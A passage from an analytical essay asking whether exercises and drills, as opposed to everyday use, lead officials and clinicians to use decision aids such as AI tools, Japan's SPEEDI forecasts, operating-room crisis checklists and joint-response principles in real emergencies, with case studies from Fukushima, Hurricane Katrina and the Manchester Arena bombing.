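Forethought therefore mainly recommends starting now, by hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and improving how agencies store and manage data. As a fallback, it proposes that people outside government prepare "emergency teams" of AI experts who could be seconded to agencies during a rushed adoption, and that they identify the main pitfalls and some simple guardrails in advance. Such teams would bring everyday experience of AI to agencies that lacked it.

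One reader of the essay objected that the government would still have to adopt outside tools and plans during the crisis, which might take as long as developing its own. Much of the delay comes from getting approval at several levels, going through procurement and training existing staff, and bringing in outside experts does not remove any of these steps.

The objection is strong if the agency has never dealt with the team before. Emergencies can shorten approvals greatly, as the attack on Pearl Harbor did for Bergquist, but his equipment and a core of trained operators were already in place. An emergency team would need similar preparations, such as security clearances, a signed contract and access to the agency's computers. The agency would have to test those arrangements by calling the team in for a day and giving it a problem, which would be an exercise. Even then, the team's experience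 would not automatically carry over to the officials who had to act on its advice.

### What ordinary work leaves out

An official can use an AI assistant every day and still be unprepared to use it in a crisis. In daily work the official asks a question and reads the answer alone, but in a crisis they might have to take over a colleague's analysis at three in the morning and explain it to a minister. Turoff and colleagues accept that daily use won't prepare people for all of this, since another of their premises is that people need training for multiple and changing roles.

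The technical setting may change too. If the discussion moves to a classified network, the commercial assistant the official knows may be unavailable or lack its usual sources. Many AI tools also run in distant data centres, so a damaged network can cut people off from them. Turoff and colleagues noted in 2008 that Hurricane Katrina and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had put physical command centres out of action. Everyday use on a good connection does not teach staff how to work when the connection fails.

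How to handle disagreement is the hardest thing to learn from routine work. Few people object to a forecast about next month's deliveries, but in a crisis, a forecast that a senior official's plan will fail gives that official strong reason to attack the forecast, the tool or the person who consulted it. The analyst then needs to know who may overrule the tool and on what grounds. An exercise can stage that argument if the official attends and the designers build the conflict into the scenario. Many exercises probably don't meet those conditions, and a tabletop exercise held in a comfortable room with a working network would also leave out the technical problems.

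### Telling the two views apart

Staff who use a tool daily but don't drill with it, or drill with it but don't use it daily, can help show which kind of practice matters. Staff who do both or neither reveal little about this.

| Experience with the tool | Prediction if everyday use matters most | Prediction if rehearsal matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work, no drills | High use rate in a crisis | Low use rate |
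| Drills, no daily work | Low use rate | High use rate |

A comparison of everyday use with drills has to allow for the amount of practice. Someone who uses a tool for an hour every day will have far more experience than someone who drills with it twice a year, and might do better for that reason alone. If equal hours of work and drill led to equal use in a crisis, the setting would not matter much, and organisations could choose whichever was cheaper.

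Selection bias is a problem here too, because keen people adopt tools early, and a tool that people choose to use every day is probably better designed than one they use only when ordered to. A fair trial would give similar offices the same forecasting system and randomly assign them either to use it in daily work or only to drill with it. Real emergencies might be too rare to show which group did better. A surprise simulation would be quicker, but it would favour the offices that had drilled, because it would resemble their drills.

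The reasons people give for not using a tool would also help show what needs to change. If staff had forgotten how to log in, they needed more practice of some kind, and daily work would probably have been enough. If they could use the tool but thought they had no authority to bring it up, or their superiors dismissed it, that would favour exercises that include the principal. If they correctly judged that the tool had nothing to add, the organisation should redesign it or stop asking people to use it.

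## The case that exercises reassure more than they prepare

Sceptics think that many exercises exist mainly to make an organisation look ready. They can draw on the sociologist Lee Clarke, who examined plans for extreme disasters such as a nuclear meltdown, a giant oil spill and a nuclear attack in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He called the plans "fantasy documents" and concluded that they had no chance of working but still served their organisations as symbols of control and order. Guillén's (2001) review of the book describes their purpose as reassuring various groups that the organisation can handle an emergency threatening thousands or even millions of lives.

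The organisation may also be reassuring itself. Clarke and the sociologist Charles Perrow studied Shoreham, a nuclear power station on Long Island that never opened commercially, and argued that organisations use plans to justify complex systems to themselves. Such plans rest on little or no experience and are often wildly unrealistic. Clarke and Perrow see this as one reason organisations that run risky technology fail to learn.

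An exercise ought to expose a plan like that, but the people who write the scenario often work for the organisation that wrote the plan, and they can choose an emergency that the plan can handle. The exercise then makes the fantasy more convincing. Reports written after a disaster can have the same effect. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that many "lessons learned" reports exist to prove that someone in authority has done something.

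Clarke studied disasters that planners have almost no experience with. His argument is weaker for an aid such as a cardiac arrest card, because hospitals treat cardiac arrests often and can find out whether the card helps.

### Scenarios that feel like forecasts

An exercise can also teach participants something false. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn that people who explore a fictional scenario tend to come away thinking it more likely. Adding events to a scenario can make it more convincing, particularly if they fit what the audience already believes, even though each one lowers the probability of the whole. Five successive events, each with a 70% chance if the previous ones have happened, have only a 17% chance of all happening (0.7⁵). People frightened by a scenario also tend to ignore probability altogether.

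Whole organisations can make this mistake. Montgomery and Nelson cite an analysis of the nuclear war scenarios that RAND, an American research organisation, used in 1960. Ninety per cent of them assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise attacks encourages governments to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, which makes accidental war more likely.

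The same thing could happen with a decision aid. An official who has practised with a forecasting tool in one vivid scenario might later ask it only about that scenario, or distrust a forecast that predicts something different. Montgomery and Nelson did not test this. Their evidence comes from general research on judgement and from historical examples, and they think scenarios are useful if people handle them carefully. They praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, for showing that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash.

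Their remedies are to use several scenarios, include some ordinary ones, involve experts and change as little as possible about the real world. The last remedy has a drawback when technology moves quickly. In 2020, one example they gave of an assumption to avoid was that humanity would soon reach a technological "singularity". A designer who applied the rule strictly that year might have left out things that AI systems can do today.

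### What organisers find out afterwards

Organisers might not notice if exercises mostly reassured people. Beerens and Tehler reviewed research on the evaluation of disaster exercises in 2016, and Skryabina and colleagues reviewed health emergency exercises in 2017. Between them, they found plenty of evidence about participants' satisfaction, which Kirkpatrick classes as reaction, but little about their performance in real emergencies, which he classes as behaviour and results.

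The gap in the evidence is partly a practical problem, because an organiser can hand out a questionnaire on the day, but the emergency may come ten years later or never. The gap therefore doesn't show that exercises fail, but it does mean an organisation could hold useless exercises for years and get good reviews every time.

Who evaluates an exercise also matters. Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had a central part in the official response to any nuclear accident. It also reviewed the results of the national nuclear drills itself, according to a 2010 report by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The regulator had commissioned that report on how to evaluate drills. The Fukushima accident a year later showed how little the drills had achieved.

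### SPEEDI and the Fukushima evacuations

The hardest case for advocates of rehearsal is SPEEDI (System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information), a Japanese computer system that forecast where radioactive material from a damaged nuclear plant would spread. Officials were to plan evacuations using SPEEDI together with ERSS, a system that used plant data to estimate how much material was escaping. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident, found that the annual national drills had used SPEEDI. But in March 2011 the government evacuated the area around the Fukushima Daiichi plant without consulting SPEEDI.

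The earthquake at 14:46 on 11 March and the tsunami that followed cut off the plant's power. In *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a separate inquiry set up by the cabinet, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, traced what happened to the data. A device that relayed readings from the reactors stood in a building with no emergency generator. In November 2010 the plant's operator, TEPCO, had tried to connect the device to a backup battery, but the cable was too short and nobody finished the job. Even if connected, the battery might have lasted only two hours, and the government's own data line failed within two hours of the earthquake. ERSS therefore had no reactor data to work with.

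SPEEDI kept running. Its operators assumed a nominal release of one becquerel of radioactivity an hour and sent the relevant agencies a new forecast every hour. Such a forecast can show which way the radiation is likely to travel, but not how dangerous it will be. The agencies thought the forecasts were useless without real doses, and none used them to discuss evacuation.

The people who chose the evacuation zones may never have heard about the forecasts. Under the government's manual, officials at an "off-site centre" about 5 km from the plant should have decided the content of the evacuation orders. But damaged roads kept many of them away, and the centre had lost power and communications, so a small group around the prime minister, Naoto Kan, took over. The committee's interim report found no sign that the science ministry, which was responsible for SPEEDI, had anyone in the room, and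 nobody there suggested using it.

The group drew circles around the plant. The committee later compared each order with the forecasts for the hours that followed.

| Order | Where SPEEDI expected the radiation to go |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23: leave the area within 3 km | Out to sea |
| 12 March, 05:44: leave the area within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and finally north |
| 12 March, 18:25: leave the area within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea until the next morning |
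| 15 March, 11:00: stay indoors between 20 and 30 km | South-west at first, then west to north-west until 2:00 the next morning |

The forecasts would probably have been most useful on 15 March, when the agencies had already been receiving them hourly for four days. That morning the town of Namie decided to move its residents to Nihonmatsu, a city about 50 km inland. The city of Minamisoma also helped people leave, and many went to Iitate and Kawamata. The committee concluded that residents of Namie and Minamisoma who set out around 3 p.m. had probably travelled in the same direction as the radiation.

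Ministers divided up responsibility for radiation data on 16 March, again without mentioning SPEEDI. The science ministry took this to mean that the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, should now run the system, and sent it two operators. The commission accepted the operators but did not think it had taken over the system. The government finished publishing the hourly forecasts on 3 May.

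The two inquiries disagree somewhat about how useful the forecasts were. NAIIC concluded that without data on the release, SPEEDI was not accurate or reliable enough to set evacuation zones. The cabinet's committee thought the forecasts could have helped officials choose which way to send people, but its interim report presumed that mentioning SPEEDI would not have changed the zones. The best reading is that the forecasts could have helped officials choose evacuation routes but were not reliable enough to determine how far people should go. A sociological study summarised in *2022 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* found that some of those involved expected too much of SPEEDI while others rejected it completely, and that this split damaged preparedness.

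### What the drills had practised

A good drill could have taught officials to use a forecast of direction when they had no data on doses. NAIIC found that the national drills did not assume a severe accident, or an accident combined with a natural disaster. The drills lost substance as they grew, and the government held them "for cosmetic purposes". They did not teach participants why tools such as SPEEDI were necessary, and participants found the drills useless when the accident came. Katsutaka Idogawa, the mayor of Futaba, a town next to the plant, told the cabinet's committee that the evacuation drills had just followed a template. TEPCO and the regulator had always assured him that there would never be an accident.

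Reassurance also influenced official policy, much as Clarke would predict. The Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its disaster guidelines in 2006 to meet new international standards. Officials had repeatedly told residents that nuclear power was safe, and the commission feared that extra precautions would worry them. It had not finished the revision when the accident happened.

In 2010 the Japanese government rehearsed for an earthquake and a nuclear accident in separate exercises, according to the Cabinet Office's outline of that year's drills. On 1 September Prime Minister Kan took part in the earthquake drill and helped make sandbags in Shizuoka Prefecture, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Disaster Prevention Day Drills for FY2010*. Seven weeks later he led the nuclear drill, which simulated an accident at the Hamaoka plant in the same prefecture. In that scenario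 the reactor lost its cooling because its water supply failed.

Kan's part in the second drill counts against the view that the main problem with exercises is leaders' absence. In *FY2010 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2010), the industry minister reports the accident and presents a proposal, and Kan declares a nuclear emergency. He then chairs a meeting of the response headquarters and holds a video conference with the governor and four mayors. The account does not mention SPEEDI, so although the annual drills used the system, the prime minister may never have had to make a decision with it.

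Less than five months later Kan had to take the same steps in a real emergency. TEPCO reported the loss of cooling to the regulator at about 16:45, and after some checks the industry minister asked Kan to declare an emergency. Kan asked whether the core could melt, how much power each reactor produced and what the law required. Officials couldn't answer many of his questions, and none had brought the text of the law, according to the committee's account of the government's response. Kan then left briefly for a meeting with other party leaders, and the government issued the declaration at 19:03. NAIIC found that he had not fully understood that the declaration was a necessary first step, although he had issued one in the October exercise. It also found no evidence that his office had used its teleconference system to share information with the agencies.

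In the drill, Kan received a finished proposal to approve, and his officials apparently got no practice in answering a prime minister who reasonably wanted to understand the problem first.

Elsewhere people did fall back on what they had practised. At 20:50 on 11 March, more than half an hour before the government's first order, the governor of Fukushima asked for the evacuation of everyone within 2 km of the plant. The prefecture chose that distance because it used it in regular drills, and it acted without specific legal authority. Officials in two towns spread the message by radio, loudspeaker vans and home visits. This fits the advocates' theory well, but it also shows the danger of relying on a practised response, because the government extended the zone to 20 km within a day.

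The drills also had some effect on expectations. Everyone who had taken part in nuclear drills wondered why the government had not used SPEEDI, according to an article from Tokyo University of Science (2012). These people knew about the aid but were not the ones deciding whether to use it.

SPEEDI shows that rehearsal in an organisation is not enough, because an agency can use an aid in its drills every year and still not use it in the decision it was built for. This does not refute the strong form of the claim, that people rarely use an aid without rehearsal.

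### Practising a plan without the means to carry it out

Some failures have little to do with whether people know the plan. In July 2004 FEMA gathered federal, state and local officials in Louisiana for an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which an imaginary storm flooded New Orleans. They worked on a response plan and recognised that many residents had no car and would be stranded. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, the plan was still unfinished, and people sheltering in the Superdome stadium waited days for buses to arrive in large numbers.

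The exercise had predicted the problem correctly. But officials who agree in an exercise that a city needs buses still have to find them, hire drivers and sign contracts. Unless someone pays for that work afterwards, the participants have practised a plan they can't carry out. They may even be worse off if their superiors now believe the problem is solved.

Fukushima had similar gaps. Only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked after the tsunami, and its monitoring vehicle had no fuel. The government's evacuation orders in 2011 displaced 146,520 people. Hospitals and nursing homes within 20 km of the plant struggled to find transport, and NAIIC reports that 60 patients died in March 2011 from complications related to the evacuation. The cabinet committee's *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012) recommended that officials hold realistic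 evacuation drills and arrange transport, shelter, food and water in advance for 100,000 people or more.

SoL's *Reflections* (2018) summarises work by Peter Denning of the US Naval Postgraduate School on disasters such as Katrina and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. He found that the quality of the response depended on the network that came together to provide relief, and was unrelated to planning or equipment. The claim about equipment is hard to believe, given how much the missing buses mattered in New Orleans. But if he is right about networks, an exercise might be worth holding just to introduce people to each other. A ten-year review of the Fukushima accident published by International House of Japan reports that disaster drills held since the accident have deepened cooperation among Japan's emergency services, though problems remain.

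### When someone else plays the president

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International called Japan's practice of drilling its prime minister every year "relatively unusual." In American nuclear command exercises, a stand-in often plays the president. Much about these exercises is secret, so it is hard to say how often presidents have taken part. Jimmy Carter, who did take part, is usually described as an exception. In Ivy League, a large exercise in March 1982, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president while Ronald Reagan watched part of it.

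Presidents have sensible reasons not to play. They have little time, and playing would show dozens of people how they might respond to a nuclear attack. But then the person who would decide in a real crisis gets no practice with the procedures or the aids. The staff practise briefing someone else, who may be more patient or better informed, and the organisers never learn which questions the president would ask. If Kan had been free to question his officials in October 2010, they might have discovered that they needed an engineer and a copy of the law.

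Taking part can also change what leaders want. Montgomery and Nelson attribute Reagan's determination to reduce nuclear dangers partly to a briefing on the American nuclear war plan, which made him more sensitive to the risk. They add that a television film about nuclear war made him more sensitive still.

### Is it all just bad rehearsal?

Advocates can reply that none of these examples shows proper rehearsal. Japan's drills left out severe accidents and combined disasters, and the officials who understood SPEEDI did not practise with the people who ordered evacuations. After the Hurricane Pam exercise, nobody finished the plan. Staff at the Fukushima plant lacked adequate procedures and training for such an accident, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Better exercises would have dealt with many of these problems,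 and Japan has since corrected some of them. The Cabinet Office now plans for its natural disaster and nuclear headquarters to respond jointly when both emergencies happen at once.

The reply is largely right about Fukushima, but it can easily make the claim untestable. If advocates count every exercise that preceded a failure as a bad one, no failure can be evidence against the claim. To avoid this, they would have to say what makes an exercise good before they know how the next crisis turns out. The following features would be fairly easy to check.

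| Feature of a good exercise | How to check it before a crisis | Japan's nuclear drills before 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The principal makes a decision using the aid | The log shows who received its output and what they decided | Kan took part, but apparently without using SPEEDI |
| The aid has to work with missing data | The scenario cuts off at least one source | The drills ignored severe and combined disasters |
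| Players don't know what will happen | Organisers keep the scenario secret and allow more than one outcome | The mayor of Futaba said they followed a template |
| The means exist | Inspectors count vehicles, fuel and signed contracts | Transport and shelter were not ready for a large evacuation |
| Someone corrects the faults | Each fault has a named owner and a deadline, and the organisers test it again | The inquiries found long delays in fixing known weaknesses |
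| Outsiders judge the result | The evaluator does not answer to the organisation | The regulator reviewed the results itself |

Japan's poor score is not evidence for the list, because the list is based partly on Japan's failures. A fair test would score many exercises now and compare how often people use the aids in later emergencies. If high-scoring exercises led to no more use than low-scoring ones, advocates would have to give up or at least weaken the claim.

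South Korea's December 2019 exercise would probably score better than the Japanese drills because the head of the laboratory centre took part and the agency fixed the gap it found. It would lose points on independence because the people who ran it also judged its value.

Even if exercises with these features work, sceptics have good reason to doubt that organisations will hold them. A realistic exercise is likely to produce embarrassing failures, and an organisation that has promised the public complete safety has little reason to arrange one. Officials at Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission hesitated even to update their guidelines for fear of alarming residents. The organisations that most need a difficult exercise may therefore be the least likely to hold one unless someone outside makes them.

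## Evidence from hospitals: does practice raise use in real emergencies?

Hospitals offer a fairer test of rehearsal than governments do. Many operating rooms have adopted the same few checklists, some with practice sessions and some without, and the emergencies these checklists cover keep happening. In the second Chicago survey, 90 anaesthesia clinicians reported 155 critical events from the previous three to six months. A civil servant may get only one chance in a career to use an evacuation forecast.

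In 1924 William Wayne Babcock, a surgeon in Philadelphia, proposed that hospitals hang a poster on the operating-room wall listing the steps for treating cardiac arrest, and drill their staff routinely. *Development of a toolkit for dissemination and implementation of the OR crisis checklists* (Berry, Hannenberg and colleagues) reports that the idea made little progress in medicine for the next 60 years. Aviation and nuclear power adopted checklists much faster.

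Even in hospitals, each type of crisis is too rare to study easily through experiments on patients, so Berry's group tested its own checklists in a simulated operating room. Most of what researchers know about real emergencies comes from asking clinicians what they did, so it depends on their memory and honesty.

### What American hospitals reported

The largest American survey concerns emergency manuals, which are sets of crisis checklists kept in operating rooms. In *Factors associated with the use of cognitive aids in operating room crises*, Alidina, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues (2018) contacted all 12,722 people who had downloaded such checklists over three years from Stanford University or Ariadne Labs in Boston. They received 1,796 replies (14.1%) and analysed 368 from American facilities that had already introduced the checklists. Of these respondents, 241 agreed that staff at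 their facility used the checklists regularly in suitable emergencies.

The researchers also asked about eight steps a facility might take to introduce the checklists: presenting them at staff meetings, forming a team from several professions, adapting the text to local conditions, running a pilot, training staff, repeating the training, monitoring use, and extending the checklists to other places where patients receive anaesthesia.

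Regular use was much more common at facilities that had taken more of the eight steps. Respondents reported it at 10 of the 39 facilities that had taken none (25.6%), 19 of the 52 that had taken one (36.5%) and 12 of the 13 that had taken all eight (92.3%). The paper's text gives 25.6% as the figure for one step, but its table shows that this is the figure for none. Most of the difference appears by the fourth step. Respondents reported regular use at 129 of the 150 facilities that had taken four or more (86%).

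Well-run hospitals may do everything more thoroughly, so the researchers used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with regular use, holding the others constant. Each further step multiplied the odds of regular use by 1.57, which would raise a facility's chance from 50% to 61%. From the same starting point, support from leaders would raise it to 77%, and time to train staff would raise it to 79%. The estimate for training time is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 92%.

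Design seemed to matter at least as much as rehearsal. At facilities that found the content or layout unsatisfactory, a 50% chance of use would fall to about 10%. Resistance from clinicians would reduce the same 50% chance to 15%. People who think good design matters more than rehearsal can therefore also cite this survey.

The evidence on drills is less clear. Facilities that used the checklists in emergency drills were more likely to report regular use in real crises. But the regression combined drills with preparing for a complex case, debriefing after an emergency and general study. Each additional activity raised the odds of regular use by 41%, and the model can't separate the contribution of drills from the rest. Debriefing may also result from use, since a team that has just worked from a checklist is likely to bring it to the discussion afterwards.

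People who answer a survey about a checklist they chose to download are probably keener on it than most. In nearly every case, one person judged both how well the facility had introduced the checklists and how often staff used them, so an enthusiast could have exaggerated both. The researchers left out 248 people who neither agreed nor disagreed that use was regular. Counting them as not reporting regular use would have lowered the overall share reporting it from 65.5% to 39%, assuming they all worked in American facilities.

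### Cards and lectures in Chicago

The Chicago department gave its clinicians cards and lectures but no simulation, and their use of aids rose by only about three percentage points. The sample was small, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about nine. The lectures may have helped a little, but they did not make the cards a normal part of emergency care.

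In 30% of the events in which clinicians used an aid, they said they had consulted it only after taking the first critical steps. Clebone and colleagues think that anaesthetists tend to "sample" an aid for a particular fact, such as a drug dose, while pilots work through a checklist in order. If so, a card that takes a team through every step may suit anaesthetists badly, and practising with it would not solve that problem.

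The reasons clinicians gave for not using an aid changed more than their behaviour did.

| Reason for not using an aid | Before the cards and lectures | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Already knew what to do, or thought it would not help | 60 (32%) | 57 (38%) |
| Not available, or forgotten | 50 (27%) | 17 (11%) |
| Someone else was running the crisis | 25 (14%) | 13 (9%) |
| Used an aid in another way | 15 (8%) | 16 (11%) |
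| No time | 14 (8%) | 19 (13%) |
| Gave no reason | 21 (11%) | 27 (18%) |

Making the cards easy to find removed one obstacle, but clinicians then met others.

Some of the people who used an aid "in another way" had learned one by heart and followed it from memory. They had arguably used the aid, but a count of how often people took one out would miss them. Practice could make clinicians less likely to take out a card, because they would know it better. Researchers who measure only how often people consult an aid might then wrongly conclude that the practice had failed.

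### Why clinicians leave the checklist alone

Huang, Hoang and colleagues (2019), in *Free Emergency Manual Books Improve Actual Clinical Use During Crisis in China*, surveyed 818 anaesthetists in China who belonged to a large online network. Asked why they had not used a manual in a crisis, 74% chose a lack of training programmes and 35% said that doctors must remember the protocols. Some did not know how to use the manual (17%) or thought their colleagues might disapprove (12%).

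These answers seem to support rehearsal much more strongly than those from Chicago, but the researchers had asked the question differently. The Chinese respondents chose from a fixed list that did not include the option that the manual would not have helped. In Chicago, clinicians gave reasons in their own words, which the researchers later sorted into categories. Respondents may also find it easier to blame the lack of a training programme than to admit that they did not want to look something up.

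In a separate question about the biggest obstacle, 56% of the Chinese anaesthetists said that events in the operating room happen too quickly. Huang's team notes that lack of training may be part of the reason. Someone who knows where to find the right page needs less time, so a shortage of time can partly reflect a lack of practice, though in other cases there really will be too little time to use the aid.

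Pride also makes some staff resist checklists. Alidina's team interviewed 37 of the American respondents about the resistance they had met. Seven described colleagues who believed they had everything memorised, and six described a fear that consulting a checklist would look weak or incompetent. Eight thought older anaesthetists were more likely to hold such views. Yet 90% of the 368 people in the main survey said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient in an emergency during an operation.

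Practice in a simulator might change these attitudes, for instance when a junior sees the head of department reading from a card. Alidina and colleagues cite a study by Low and others in which physicians said after training that they did not think using an aid showed a lack of competence. But practice does not guarantee use. Berry and colleagues report that even in the simulator, surgical teams sometimes ignore the checklist or skip parts of it, although they generally support the idea of memory aids.

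After training at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, anaesthetists, who had received the most time in the simulator, knew the most about the checklists, while surgeons, who had taken little part, knew the least. This is evidence about awareness, not use, but surgeons' awareness may still matter because an anaesthetist who wants to use a checklist may need the surgeon's cooperation.

### A competition in Zhongshan

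In 2017 the anaesthesia society of Zhongshan, a city in southern China, held a contest called Simulation Wars. Each hospital team wrote and filmed a simulated emergency in which it used a Chinese translation of the Stanford manual. The teams then performed live in a final and watched each other. They had to assign a leader, follow the manual and give each other feedback. Unlike the Chicago clinicians, they rehearsed with the aid itself, and they did so many times before the final.

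Huang, Parus and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation Competition Enhances Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events*, surveyed the anaesthetists at two of the participating hospitals a year after the competition and compared the answers with an earlier survey. The share who said they had used a manual in at least one real critical event in the past year rose from 67% (30 of 45) before the competition to 85% (41 of 48) afterwards. Nearly nine in ten of the anaesthetists responded to each survey.

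The paper's title credits the competition with the increase, but the study had no control group. Chinese anaesthesia organisations were promoting the manuals across the country during this period, and anaesthetists had downloaded 125,000 copies in the six months after publication. Use in Zhongshan might therefore have risen without the competition.

The increase was also uneven. The figure rose from 13 of 19 to 15 of 19 at one hospital, and from 17 of 26 to 26 of 29 at the other. Whether the combined change is statistically significant depends on the test. An ordinary chi-squared test gives a probability of about 0.03 that chance alone would produce a difference this large, but the usual correction for small samples raises it to about 0.06, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Both calculations treat the two surveys as separate groups of people, although many of the same anaesthetists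 presumably answered both.

Before the competition, 43 of 45 anaesthetists had studied the manual alone or in groups, so that share could hardly rise. The lack of a rise is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' argument that the competition must have contributed directly.

Only a few anaesthetists competed, while the survey went to everyone in both departments. If the contest caused the increase, most of it must have come from people who had not taken part. The researchers suggest that competitors became advocates who taught their colleagues. This is plausible, and it would mean that fewer people need to rehearse than it seems, but the survey did not record who had competed or who had learned from them.

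### Why 9% and 85% are not comparable

The results from Chicago and Zhongshan are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of events and the second is a share of people. After lectures, clinicians in Chicago used an aid in 9% of events. After a simulation competition, 85% of anaesthetists in Zhongshan had used a manual at least once in a year.

Someone who rarely uses an aid can still easily use it at least once in a year. If an anaesthetist has a 9% chance of using the manual in each emergency, independently of the others, the chance of using it at least once is 38% over five emergencies (1 − 0.91⁵) and 85% over 20. The second figure is the same as in Zhongshan after the competition.

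The yearly figure can also rise without any change in behaviour. At the same 9% chance per emergency, an anaesthetist with 12 emergencies a year has a 68% chance of using the manual at least once, so an increase from 12 emergencies to 20 would reproduce almost all of the improvement in Zhongshan. Real emergencies are unlikely to increase that much, but the survey let respondents decide what counted as a critical event, and people who have recently practised for emergencies may notice or remember more of them.

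The American survey used yet another measure. Respondents could call use "regular" whether staff consulted the checklist in a third of emergencies or in nearly all of them. To compare the effects of lectures and simulation, researchers would need to count suitable emergencies in both places and record what the team did in each one. Debriefing teams straight after every emergency would work better than asking them to remember a whole year.

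### Manchester's hospitals

The tabletop Exercise Elsa and the real-time Exercise Socrates took place about eight weeks before the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people. Socrates simulated a similar attack, which combined a suicide bombing with a gun attack at Manchester airport.

Skryabina and colleagues later compared 36 responders who had taken part in an exercise with 50 who had not. Three of the 36 had attended a different exercise, in London. On average, those who had taken part rated their own training at 3.61, and the others rated theirs at 3.06. This was the only significant difference in 18 comparisons. With that many comparisons, one is quite likely to look significant by chance, but this result (p = 0.001) was strong enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

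The two groups gave similar answers on most other points. They rated their own performance on the night about equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, and were equally likely to report following their major incident plan.

The exercises may have made people feel better prepared without changing what they did. The comparison may also hide much of the benefit, because staff who had missed the exercises worked alongside colleagues who had attended and could have guided them. One consultant said that colleagues had told those who took part that they were glad to have them there, because the participants knew what they were doing. The researchers also noted that the response relied too heavily on these experienced people, which would have been a problem if fewer had been available.

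Interviews with 21 responders give a better idea of how practice helped. One responder panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found an action card listing the tasks for the role and "fell into training mode". The responder turned on the computers, phones and television in the control room and worked through the tasks, but was unsure whether it would have gone as well six months after the exercise. In this case the card and the practice worked together, as advocates expect.

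The new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, by contrast, was still a draft on the night of the attack, so somebody had to decide whether to use it. Socrates had given them confidence in the plan through evidence that hospitals could handle its numbers during the first two hours. Rehearsal helped here less by building a habit than by showing that the plan was sound. A small team might have produced the same evidence with a well-designed test, without training hundreds of people.

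Participants also changed how they worked in ways that involved no aid. One doctor had learned from the exercise to keep space free in the operating theatre for head injuries, and believed this had saved lives. Between the exercise and the attack, staff had fixed some simple problems with blood supplies. These are benefits of the exercise, but they do not show that people use aids more after practice.

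Participants were much more likely to say that Socrates, the operation-based exercise, had helped them than that Elsa, the tabletop, had (86% against 38%). The fairest comparison comes from the eight people who attended both, of whom five said that Socrates had helped and three said that Elsa had. This difference still favours Socrates, but it is much smaller and could easily be chance. Among those who attended only Socrates, 19 of 20 said that it had helped. Part of the gap probably reflects the different jobs of the people who attended each exercise.

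The study relies on volunteers describing their own performance months later. Three of its five authors worked in Public Health England's Emergency Response Department when the exercises took place, although they were not on the teams that delivered them. They call the evidence objective, which is too generous for a survey of perceptions. Still, the account of how the service adopted the draft plan is specific. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, agreed that the plan had worked well once the ambulance service activated it. Casualties went to hospitals equipped for their injuries, where staff were waiting for them. But the inquiry was concerned about how long casualties had waited at the scene before that.

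### The police exercise a year earlier

A similar delay had occurred in another exercise, Winchester Accord, in May 2016. Greater Manchester Police took a leading part in the exercise, which staged an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. Sky News' *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that the police did not call firefighters and paramedics forward for more than two hours. Michael Lawlor, a fire station manager, told the inquiry that both services had expected a call from police commanders. Saunders suggested that the exercise had been "quite a disaster", according to Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*.

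The exercise also overwhelmed the Force Duty Officer, who has broad command of the police response in its early stages. A later exercise, Sherman, simulated an attack in the City Room in July 2016, ten months before the bomb exploded in that foyer, according to The Independent. The Independent's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* reports that in November the police inspectorate warned the force that its duty officer might be unable to cope if it declared a marauding firearms attack.

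On the night of the bombing the duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, declared Operation Plato, the police response to such an attack, but did not tell the ambulance and fire services. He told the inquiry this was deliberate, because he feared they would not send key responders into the City Room. Saunders instead found that he "simply had too much to do", according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*. Within half an hour of the explosion, he was hard to reach by phone.

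Only one paramedic was in the City Room during the first 44 minutes. Firefighters, who had suitable stretchers and training, did not reach the arena for more than two hours. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards and crowd barriers. The inquiry concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with a better response.

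Greater Manchester Police admitted in November 2022 that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer. One of these exercises, Winchester Accord, had exposed the weakness a year before the attack. The hospitals had fixed their problems with blood supplies in less than two months. The police had longer, but their problem was harder because they needed to redesign a commander's job and agree procedures with other services.

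The emergency services also had an aid for working together, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). These require commanders to meet in one place, or at least communicate well, and to share their assessments of risk. Commanders did neither on the night. This failure was so serious that Saunders suggested during the hearings that the services should abandon JESIP. Witnesses persuaded him that its principles were right, and he concluded that the services needed more practice and "the right sort of practice".

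His explanation is close to that of the advocates of rehearsal. If JESIP had been part of responders' "muscle memory", he wrote, they would have noticed that the fire service was missing. But when crews practised a joint response in Winchester Accord, they waited for a call that didn't come. Advocates could argue that people repeated what they had rehearsed. It is hard to know whether the rehearsal influenced anyone in 2017, because firefighters also couldn't get through to the police. Either way, repeating an exercise without correcting its faults would have been poor preparation.

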